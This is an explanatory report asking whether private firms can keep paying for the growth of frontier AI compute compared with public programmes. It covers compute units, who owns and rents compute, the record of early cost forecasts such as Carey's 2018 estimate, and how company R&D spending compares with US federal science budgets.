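# Can private firms sustain the growth of frontier AI compute, compared with public programmes?

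## What is being compared, and how is it measured?

Frontier AI compute is the computing power used to train and run the most advanced AI systems. The amount used for the largest systems has grown several-fold each year for over a decade, and private companies have paid for nearly all of the recent growth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 machines built for AI, puts the companies' share of total capacity at 40% in 2019 and 80% in 2025, when the public sector held less than 20%.

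How long companies can keep paying for compute, and whether governments could match them, are questions about money as much as hardware. The available figures come from chip sales, company accounts, state budgets and estimates of what a single AI model cost, and many that look comparable are not.

### Operations, chips and machines

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and using it means multiplying and adding them. Each such operation on decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training adjusts the model's numbers until it performs well. A training run is the computation that produces one model, and its size is its total number of FLOP. Inference is running the finished model for users, and every answer takes more FLOP. Training and inference can use the same chips, so a company with many paying users also owns or rents chips that it could use for training. OpenAI's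 *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* made this point in 2018, when most neural network computing was already inference.

FLOP measure an amount of computation, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, puts the training compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, at 1,860 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, so the run used roughly 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform just under 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. A thousand H100s at full speed would perform that many operations in a little under a day, though real training runs fall well short of full speed.

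Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others make chips that differ widely in computing power, so adding up the world's stock requires a common unit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, uses the H100-equivalent. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the roughly 800,000 Google TPUs that the chip company Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents.

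The H100-equivalent is a convenient but somewhat crude unit. It is based on chips' specification sheets and measures raw arithmetic better than the ability to serve users. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Totals also depend on whether chips are counted when they are sold or when they start running. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number running in data centres at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long installation takes.

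Companies often describe a data centre by its electrical power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The number of H100-equivalents per gigawatt rises as chips become more efficient.

### Owners and renters

The companies that own the most compute, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most advanced models. Google and Meta belong to both groups. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, mostly from hyperscalers and from smaller cloud firms such as CoreWeave.

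A ranking by ownership is therefore very different from a ranking by use. Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total, but it rents much of that capacity to outside customers and also uses some for advertising and search. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of how much each developer could use at that date. OpenAI, which would hardly appear in a ranking by ownership, had the highest estimate at 1.7 million, followed by Google DeepMind at 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory at 1.0 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, at 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead.

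These roles are also shifting. SpaceXAI, which used to own most of the compute it used, now rents its first large data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

Sometimes no single party is clearly the owner of the compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. A special purpose vehicle, a company set up for one transaction, borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Other companies build and own the halls that will house such chips, and Fluidstack rents the halls and supplies the space to Anthropic. Anthropic has the use of the chips, but the lenders have a claim on them if it stops paying.

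### Four sums of money

The cost of a training run is the narrowest figure people quote. Chips outlast any one run, so charging their full price to a single model would overstate its cost. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) instead amortise the hardware. They work out what the chips, servers and networking cost to acquire, estimate how fast they lose value, and charge the run only for the share it uses up, plus energy. Staff costs can be added. The choice of measure makes a large difference. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero on hardware that cost as much as $35 million, but Carey estimated that the final run cost around $3 million and the whole experiment, including trial runs, $10 million.

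A developer's yearly compute bill covers training, testing and serving all its models. Anthropic's compute cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

A research budget only partly overlaps with the compute bill. It includes researchers' salaries but not the cost of serving customers, and at a company like Amazon it also covers much that is unrelated to AI. Epoch AI uses press reports of Anthropic's projections to divide the company's 2025 expenses of $9.7 billion into $4.1 billion of compute for research and training, $2.7 billion of compute for inference, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. By this breakdown, the compute bill was $6.8 billion and the research budget was $4.1 billion plus an unknown share of the salaries.

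Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. Analysts compare it with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. Capex is the best single guide to how much compute a hyperscaler is adding, but it can be close to meaningless for a company that rents its compute. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

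A hypothetical one-gigawatt data centre can appear in all four. In Epoch AI's model, it costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI converts the up-front cost into a yearly one by multiplying it by a capital recovery factor, the fixed annual payment per dollar that repays the purchase with a normal return over the asset's life. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks, which age fast, and 0.13 for buildings. The total, including running costs, is about $8.5 billion a year.

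Suppose a hyperscaler builds the site and rents all of it to one developer at cost, without the margin a real landlord would add. The developer splits the capacity evenly between research and inference, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, and one training run occupies the research half for 90 days.

| Sum | Where it appears | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | The hyperscaler's accounts, mostly before opening | $38 billion, once |
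| Yearly compute bill | The developer's accounts | $8.5 billion a year |
| Research budget | The developer's accounts, with salaries on top | About $4.3 billion a year |
| Cost of the training run | Analysts' estimates | About $1 billion |

Figures of $1 billion and $38 billion are both correct for the same building. Adding the hyperscaler's capital spending to the developer's bill would count the same chips twice. The cost of the training run also doesn't measure the full cost of making the model, because much research compute goes into experiments that never become products. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other research than on final training runs.

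The $8.5 billion also depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. The site costs about $13 billion a year if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Rents can differ even more from the owner's cost, since they depend on the contract and on how scarce chips are. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year deals. Anthropic's short-term compute cost $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The hardware in Colossus had cost an estimated $7 billion as of March 2025 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*). In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its successor. The purchase price and the rent cover different sets of chips, so they can't be compared exactly,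 but Epoch AI suspects a large premium.

### How compute, spending and prices fit together

The compute that a buyer gets is the money spent multiplied by the compute each dollar buys. That second quantity is price-performance. Growth rates then multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

If compute grows fourfold in a year and chips deliver 1.3 times as much compute per dollar, spending must grow by a factor of 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, described the trend in these terms to Fortune (2024), with the cost of training roughly tripling each year. After three years at that pace, compute would be 64 times as large and spending about 29 times as large. If price-performance doubled every year instead, the same increase in compute would require only 8 times the spending, so better chips could matter as much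 as bigger budgets.

The identity holds by definition only when its terms refer to the same thing. Cottier and colleagues measured the amortised cost of the most compute-intensive models directly and found that it had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. This is a little slower than Sevilla's tripling, but it need not contradict the arithmetic, because compute growth and hardware prices may both have differed over the longer period.

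For renters, the relevant price is the hourly charge for a chip, which can rise even as chips improve. This charge rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A developer that wanted four times as many hours on the same chips would therefore have had to pay 5.2 times as much.

A stock of chips also grows differently from a year's purchases. If a company spends the same sum every year while price-performance improves 1.3-fold annually, it has 2.3 times its original capacity after its second purchase and about 4 times after its third, provided the old chips keep working. Flat spending therefore still adds compute for years, but the stock's annual growth factor falls towards 1.3.

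### What counts as a public programme

A computing programme may be called public because a government owns the computers, pays for them, or decides what they are for. The machines at the US national laboratories are state-owned. A university cluster bought with a research grant is state-funded, although the university owns it. A programme is state-directed when a government sets the goal and companies do the work, perhaps on their own premises and with some of their own money. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which Carey used to gauge how much the United States might spend on AI, combined public money with public direction and relied on private contractors for much of the work.

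A lot of compute can count as either public or private, depending on whether it is classified by government backing or by ownership. "Sovereign AI" is Nvidia's term for computing projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate in their national interest. Such projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, yet companies appear to own most of them, as Epoch AI notes. The "China" category in the same data covers chips sold to companies based in China, so it does not indicate ownership by the Chinese state. Most published public and private shares, including the fall to below 20%, measure ownership rather than how much compute a government pays for or directs.

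### What "keeping pace" can mean

In 2018 Carey estimated that companies could keep pace with the growth rate of the largest AI experiments for 3.5 to 4.5 years. Keeping pace is a severe standard, because a company that had been quadrupling its compute every year would fail if it then only doubled it.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while that of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold. Private firms could therefore grow much more slowly than they have recently and still keep or widen their lead over the public sector, unless a government decided to spend on a much larger scale.

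Solvency, the ability to pay debts as they fall due, is a separate matter, and an operating loss does not show that a company is insolvent. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $17 billion, but $2 billion of its expenses were charges that used no cash. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, are a harder test of its solvency. Those payments stretch over many years, and much of the revenue that must cover them does not exist yet. A developer could protect its solvency by ordering less, but it would grow more slowly.

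## What did the early estimates predict, and how did they fare?

The early estimates of how long companies could pay for AI compute all extended one trend line, from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). OpenAI's researchers estimated the training compute of well-known systems from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, to AlphaGo Zero in late 2017. Over that time, the compute used in the largest training run grew by a factor of 300,000. The original text, quoted by AI Impacts, gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, which OpenAI later changed to 3.4. Both figures mean growth of about 11-fold a year, which OpenAI rounded to ten.

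### The 2018 trend

When a paper described its system in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations needed for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, usually assuming that they ran at a third of that peak. AlexNet, which trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, comes to 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by the first method and 0.0058 by the second. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with a 300,000-fold increase.

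Some points on the chart were rougher estimates. Google's production translation system, one of the largest runs shown, had trained on 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the research version but made one pass through it instead of ten, which implied 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI multiplied the research version's compute by about 32, the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale.

OpenAI thought the growth in frontier AI compute could last several more years, because the largest runs used hardware that had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computing hardware. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a stronger prediction to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He said that, with hardware that already existed, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years."

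### Carey's calculation

Carey published his essay that July and called Brockman's prediction bold. His method needs a current cost, a ceiling on what someone could spend, and the rate at which the cost grows:

years left = log(ceiling ÷ current cost) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of cost)

Carey used $10 million as the current cost, which was the upper end of his estimate for the whole AlphaGo Zero experiment. The final run alone would have cost $35 million at the public rental price of Google's chips. Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that, and added an allowance for trial runs.

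Carey assumed that a company might spend up to $20 billion on a single experiment, about a year's research and development budget at Amazon ($22.6 billion) or Google ($16.6 billion), which had the largest such budgets. For the US government he assumed $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share spent on the Manhattan Project.

Carey estimated that costs were growing a little more slowly than compute, because chips were getting cheaper. Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold every 0.97 years. Chip price-performance had improved tenfold every 4 years over the previous quarter-century, but only about tenfold every 12 years more recently. Using both rates, Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

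On these assumptions, companies could sustain the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. If new hardware made compute 1,000 times cheaper, on top of the ordinary improvement, the trend could last another 3 to 4 years. This gives Carey's outer limit of ten years.

In this calculation, the government has ten times as much money as the companies, but it can sustain the growth for little more than a year longer because costs grow tenfold in about a year. For the same reason, even a large error in the spending ceiling only modestly changes the date when costs would reach it.

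### A slip in the arithmetic

The cost-growth figures contain a mistake. The number of tenfold increases in cost per year should equal the number for compute minus the number for price-performance. Compute grew tenfold every 0.97 years, which is 1 ÷ 0.97, or 1.03, tenfold increases a year. In a footnote, Carey put 0.97 into the formula instead of 1.03.

With slow price improvement, the correct calculation gives 1.032 − 1/12 = 0.949 tenfold increases in cost a year, or one every 1.05 years, so the cost multiplies by 8.9 each year. With fast improvement, it gives 1.032 − 1/4 = 0.782, or one every 1.28 years, so the cost multiplies by 6.1 each year.

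| Quantity, in years | As Carey calculated it | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the cost to grow tenfold | 1.13 to 1.39 | 1.05 to 1.28 |
| Companies reach $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 | 3.5 to 4.2 |
| US government reaches $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| Extra time from 1,000-fold cheaper hardware | 3.4 to 4.2 | 3.2 to 3.8 |

The error in the footnote's formula has little effect here only because compute was growing almost exactly tenfold a year. That is about one order of magnitude, and a number close to one nearly equals its reciprocal. Reusing the formula with a different growth rate could give a badly wrong result.

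The starting date makes a larger difference. Carey counted from July 2018, although AlphaGo Zero dates from October 2017. The March 2019 forum post *On AI and Compute* counted from AlphaGo Zero's release and estimated that companies had only about 2.5 years left. On Carey's dates and the corrected figures, companies would run out of money in 2022, compared with 2021 on the post's dates.

### The 2022 forecast

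Carey's forecast period for companies had almost ended when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *AI and Compute* in January 2022. In it, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated the cost of the 3.4-month doubling trend from Google's cloud prices, about $450 per petaflop/s-day if the chips ran at full advertised speed. At that rate, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost $1.65 million to train, although they thought $4.6 million was more realistic.

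By the end of 2021, the trend line had reached just over a million petaflop/s-days, or more than $450 million for one model. If prices stayed constant, the cost of a model would match that of the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion US fusion laboratory, by October 2022. It would match the $13.25 billion cost of the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and exceed US GDP in June 2026. The 2026 date is consistent with the trend's doubling time of 3.4 months, since going from $450 million to about $25 trillion takes nearly 16 doublings, or about four and a half years.

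Lohn and Musser then relaxed the assumption of constant prices. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass GDP five months later, in November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would move to May 2027.

They also considered the supply of chips, estimating from Nvidia's sales that about 35 million AI chips a year were going into data centres. If compute growth stayed on trend, by December 2025 a single model would need every data-centre chip in the world for three years. They acknowledged that the chip count was probably too high, because data-centre chips cost more than gaming chips and so made up a larger share of Nvidia's revenue than of the units it sold. But a tenfold error would change the date by only a year.

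The remaining obstacle was engineering. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so developers had to split each model across many chips that constantly exchanged results. Lohn and Musser called the resulting congestion "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted that developers could split language models much further.

They expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest, and suspected that it already had. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with 20,000 on the trend line. They expected compute to keep growing, but more slowly, and progress to depend more on better algorithms, more efficient hardware and systems built for particular uses.

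### What developers actually trained

These extrapolations can be tested against the largest training runs of the time. Carey's notes give 1.3 × 10^7 petaflop/s-days, about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, for a point at the end of March 2022. If the trend had continued for five more years, as Brockman expected, it would have reached about 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP by the middle of 2023. The actual sizes below come from Epoch AI's model database.

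| Date | Size on the 2018 trend (FLOP) | Largest listed run (FLOP) | Trend ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 9 × 10^25 (Lohn and Musser's line) | 2.0 × 10^24 (Google's FLAN) | 45 |
| Spring 2022 | 1.1 × 10^27 (Carey) | 2.5 × 10^24 (Google's PaLM) | 450 |
| Mid-2023 | 2.3 × 10^28 (Brockman's five years) | 2.1 × 10^25 (OpenAI's GPT-4) | 1,100 |

Lohn and Musser's figure is about a seventh of what Carey's extrapolation gives for the same date, probably because Carey started from AlphaGo Zero itself, which was unusually large for its time. Developers had trained nothing close to either size by then. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. It used about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of what Carey's trend implied for early 2022. In September 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative was still asking forecasters, in *Will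 a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), whether anyone would train a model with 10^27 FLOP before June 2027.

The largest training run with a published compute estimate is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI still called it the largest known run. The estimate is uncertain because it rests largely on company statements that Epoch AI describes as often vague.

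It is probably no longer the largest run. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra in its biggest run so far, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A hundred thousand H100s working at a third of their peak 8-bit speed would take nearly six months to perform 10^27 operations. OpenAI used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are more than twice as fast, so two and a half months might have been enough. Astra may therefore have passed 10^27, but this is a guess because we don't know how long the run lasted. If so, it reached Carey's figure more than four years after the date on his trend.

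### When did the trend break?

By one account, the trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI described it. In *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) added estimates for newer experiments to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. A 3.5-month doubling time would have produced about ten doublings.

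This standstill depends heavily on the estimate for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI put its training compute at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, and GPT-3 used less than twice as much. But Epoch AI's database now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times lower. If that figure is right, AlphaGo Zero never held the record, and the largest training run up to mid-2018 was ResNeXt-101 32x48d, an image-recognition model from May of that year, at 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 used 36 times as much compute two years later, so on these figures compute doubled about every five months instead of standing still.

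The lower figure also brings Carey's projection closer to what happened. Starting from 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP and applying the same growth gives about 6 × 10^25 for spring 2022. PaLM fell short of this by a factor of 24, compared with 450 using the higher figure. The size of the miss is therefore quite uncertain, but the projection was too high with either figure. The revision affects Carey's time limits less than his FLOP projection, because the limits start from a dollar cost he calculated from hardware and rental prices.

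Even with the revision, compute grew quickly before 2017. Google's translation system of September 2016 used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which implies a doubling every 3.5 months even without AlphaGo Zero. But the translation figure includes the rough factor of 32, so it only weakly supports such a precise rate.

### Growth slowed before the money ran out

Carey described his figures as upper limits and wrote that the trend might stop sooner. As upper limits, they were right, and so was CSET's forecast of a break. But the accuracy of these forecasts doesn't show that companies reached a spending limit, because the growth rate fell long before any known training run cost $20 billion. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, with the cost of the largest growing 2.4-fold a year. Carey's corrected calculation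 has that cost growing 6.1- to 8.9-fold a year.

The assumed growth rate changes the answer more than any other assumption. With the same $10 million start and growth of 2.4-fold a year, companies would reach the same $20 billion ceiling in 8.7 years instead of 3.5 to 4.2. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a faster rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, companies would reach the ceiling in 6.1 years.

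Part of the early growth was probably a one-time catch-up. Before 2012, researchers rarely used graphics chips for machine learning, and most leading results over the next two years used between one and eight of them. By 2016 and 2017, large companies were running experiments on hundreds of chips, and Google had begun to use chips of its own design. A company that already owns thousands of chips can scale up a two-chip experiment a hundredfold without buying anything. Once the largest runs fill whole data centres, every further increase requires construction and new money.

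The assumptions about chip prices held up much better. Carey's range is equivalent to price-performance improving 1.2- to 1.8-fold a year, and *Trends in AI* measures 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Lohn and Musser's fastest main case, a doubling every two years, was slightly too slow, but they calculated that even a doubling every year would only have delayed the point at which projected costs reached GDP to the end of the decade.

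The early estimates were too pessimistic about engineering. The largest system they described, Megatron-Turing, used 4,480 chips. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, Brockman said Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Developers have therefore found ways to coordinate over 20 times as many chips as Megatron-Turing used.

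Lohn and Musser also underrated what a private company would pay for. They calculated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) would take 83,000 chips running for a year and cost over $2 billion, which they called very expensive but well within a state's means. At their assumed chip speed, that is about 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. In 2025 a private company trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, one using less compute than that and the other more. Growth did slow, as they forecast, but compute for frontier language models still grew fivefold a year, enough to multiply it by 625 in four years.

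### Research budgets were not a ceiling

Carey's ceiling was generous in one way, because no company was likely to stop all its other research for a year to pay for one experiment. *On AI and Compute* made this point in 2019 and treated its own estimate of 2.5 years as an upper limit, because money for AI would have to displace other projects. A footnote added that this would be wrong if companies kept "ratcheting up" their total research budgets, as Amazon and Google were both doing.

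If the ceiling grows, the formula's denominator becomes the logarithm of the ratio of cost growth to ceiling growth. Suppose research budgets, and so the ceiling, rise by 20% a year. If costs grow 8.9-fold a year, they reach the ceiling only about four months later than they would if it were fixed, so a fixed ceiling was a reasonable simplification in 2018. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year, they take 11 years to reach the ceiling instead of 8.7. The slower costs grow, the more the ceiling's level and growth rate matter.

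The research budget was also the wrong measure of what companies could spend on compute. They buy chips and data centres mainly through capital expenditure, and can use the same machines to serve paying customers. Developers that own few machines can rent them with money from investors or customers. Anthropic, which did not exist when Carey set his ceiling, has a contract for the Colossus data centres at up to $15 billion a year, three quarters of that ceiling. The contract runs until May 2029, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026).

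The contract covers far more than one experiment, so it doesn't break the ceiling as Carey defined it. It does show that the price of the largest run is now a poor guide to what a developer can spend. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier, but Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. Much of that money went into experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites the argument of Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas that a developer should get the algorithm right in such experiments before committing to a large run.

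## How do company research budgets compare with government science budgets?

Research budgets were a poor guide to the upper limit on compute spending, but they are still a common way to compare companies with governments. On the simplest count, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Apple and Microsoft together reported about $294 billion of research and development (R&D) and similar costs for 2025, while the US federal government committed about $194 billion to R&D. The companies would not be ahead without one line in Amazon's accounts, which only partly covers research.

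### The figures for 2025

Alphabet (2026) reported R&D expenses of $61.1 billion for 2025, and Meta (2026) reported $57.4 billion. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Apple's in September, so both have published figures for 2026. Microsoft (2026) reported $35.6 billion, up 9%. Apple spent $45.8 billion, up 32% (MacDailyNews, 2026). PortfolioSavvy's *Research and Development Expense of Apple Inc* gives Apple's 2025 figure, drawn from company filings. Amazon's income statement has no line for R&D, so analysts usually use its "technology and infrastructure" costs instead.

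The federal total comes from an official survey of what agencies commit to spend, which Gowder summarises for SSTI, a group that follows US science policy. Four civilian budgets matter most for science. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) fund medical research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) supports basic research in the other sciences and engineering, and the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) describes it as a major source of money for universities. The Department of Energy's Office of Science pays for physics, large laboratories and supercomputers, and NASA's science directorate pays for space missions. The 2025 figures for these budgets come from a Physics Today chart, and the 2026 figures come from a table by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026), except for the NIH's, which is from Cummings's *Congress Preserves $48.7B for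 NIH, Rejecting Administration's 40% Cut Proposal* (2026).

| Billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026, where available |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (technology and infrastructure) | 108.5 | |
| Alphabet | 61.1 | |
| Meta | 57.4 | |
| Apple | 34.6 | 45.8 |
| Microsoft | 32.5 | 35.6 |
| **Five companies** | **294.0** | |
| **US federal R&D, all agencies** | **194.1** | |
| NIH | 48.3 | 48.7 |
| NSF | 9.06 | 8.75 |
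| DOE Office of Science | 8.24 | 8.40 |
| NASA science | 7.33 | 7.25 |

The agency rows are whole budgets, and most of that money is already in the federal total, so the two shouldn't be added together.

Very little of the federal money goes to AI. Civilian agencies spend only a few billion dollars a year on research they classify as AI. Other governments' science budgets are also small compared with the companies'. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, has about €95 billion for the seven years to 2027, or around €13.5 billion a year. That is roughly a quarter of Alphabet's R&D spending, although European countries fund most of their public research separately. China's central government budgeted 398 billion yuan for science and technology in 2025. At market exchange rates this is about $55 billion, slightly less than Meta's R&D expense, but that money buys more research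 in China than $55 billion would in the United States, and provinces and cities spend roughly twice that amount on top of the central budget.

### Growth since 2017

Between 2017 and 2025, Amazon's figure grew 4.8-fold from the $22.6 billion that Carey used, or about 22% a year, while R&D spending at Google's parent grew 3.7-fold from $16.6 billion, or 18% a year. Amazon's 2017 figure comes from the same line of its accounts, then called "technology and content". But Amazon attributes the latest increase, from $88.5 billion to $108.5 billion, mainly to infrastructure, so Google's growth rate is the better guide to how fast a company's research spending has risen.

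The four science agencies' combined budget grew from about $53 billion in 2017 to $73 billion in 2025, or 4% a year. US consumer prices rose by about 30% over the same period, so the real increase was only around 6%.

Recent federal R&D totals are even flatter. Traders Union's *U.S. federal R&D obligations edge higher* gives $186.1 billion for 2023, $194.2 billion for 2024 and a projected $194.1 billion for 2025. In 2025, Alphabet's R&D expenses rose by $11.8 billion and Meta's by $13.5 billion, each increase larger than the NSF's entire budget.

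The White House has tried to cut government science funding sharply. It asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF in 2026, but Congress provided $8.75 billion. For 2027 it has asked for about $4.0 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* reports that some members of Congress are again resisting, while others are considering moderate cuts. Flat budgets over the next few years look like a fairly good outcome for the science agencies.

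### What counts as research at a company

Amazon's $108.5 billion covers the pay of its researchers and engineers, but also the upkeep of its online shops and the cost of running data centres, including electricity, rent and the falling value of servers. Amazon allocates most of its technology infrastructure to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other businesses.

AWS had revenue of $128.7 billion in 2025 and an operating profit of $45.6 billion, so it cost about $83 billion to run. Amazon reports most of those costs under technology and infrastructure, so as a rough estimate, more than $41 billion of that line belongs to the cloud business. Some of that money pays AWS engineers to develop new services, so subtracting all of it would remove too much from an estimate of research spending. The line also includes most of the cost of Amazon's satellite network, including the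 launches.

Without Amazon, the other four companies spent $185.5 billion on research in 2025, about 4% less than the federal government. Using Microsoft's and Apple's 2026 figures raises their total to $199.8 billion, which is more than the 2025 federal total. Whether big technology companies outspend the federal government on research depends on how we treat Amazon's cloud business and which 12-month period we use.

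The other companies' R&D figures are closer to actual research spending, but they also include costs that funded little or no research and would not appear in a government science budget. Alphabet's 2025 figure includes most of a $2.1 billion charge that arose because employees are paid partly in shares of Waymo, its self-driving car company, and those shares rose in value. Microsoft's 2026 figure includes a write-down in its Xbox games business.

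### Where the data centres go

The largest accounting difference concerns machines. A company records its capital expenditure on servers as an expense spread over the years it expects to use them. This yearly expense is called depreciation, and only the part related to research counts as R&D.

Suppose a company buys $6 billion of servers for its researchers and expects them to last six years. It reports $6 billion of capital expenditure in the year of purchase and $1 billion of R&D expense in each of the six years. If customers use the servers half the time, the R&D expense falls to $500 million a year, and the other $500 million becomes a cost of serving customers.

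When a company buys more servers every year, its depreciation lags far behind its spending. If purchases double annually and each batch lasts six years, the annual depreciation charge is only about a third of what the company spends on servers that year. The gap was even wider at Alphabet, which had $91.4 billion of capital expenditure and $21.1 billion of depreciation in 2025. Some of its purchases were land and buildings, which lose value slowly or not at all, and some equipment wasn't yet in use.

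Microsoft's R&D expense reflects little of its recent increase in capital spending. In its latest year, spending on property and equipment rose by $51.4 billion, while R&D expense rose by $3.1 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. Even if these companies stopped increasing their purchases now, depreciation would still push up their R&D expenses for several years.

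Alphabet's accounts also roughly indicate how much new equipment its researchers use. Total depreciation rose by $5.8 billion in 2025, and $2.4 billion of that increase, about two fifths, was in R&D. The estimate is rough because a change in how a company uses its older machines can also affect the R&D figure.

Governments count equipment differently from companies. The official statistics in the NCSES's *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) use budget authority, the legal permission to make commitments that lead to payments. An agency with permission to buy a $6 billion computer would record the full $6 billion at the start. The Congressional Research Service's federal R&D total for 2025, $192.2 billion, also includes facilities and equipment. In years of heavy construction, company R&D figures therefore understate what companies are putting into research, compared with the figures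 for a government doing the same.

Adding capital expenditure to R&D would overstate research spending. The sum would include data centres that only serve customers, and it would count research servers twice, once in capital expenditure when the company bought them and again in R&D as they depreciated.

### What counts as research in government

The usual objection to comparing these budgets is that companies develop things to sell, while governments pay for basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in mind. This is true of the companies. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all describe their research costs in terms of products and services, and US surveys have long found that nearly four fifths of business R&D is development and less than a tenth is basic research.

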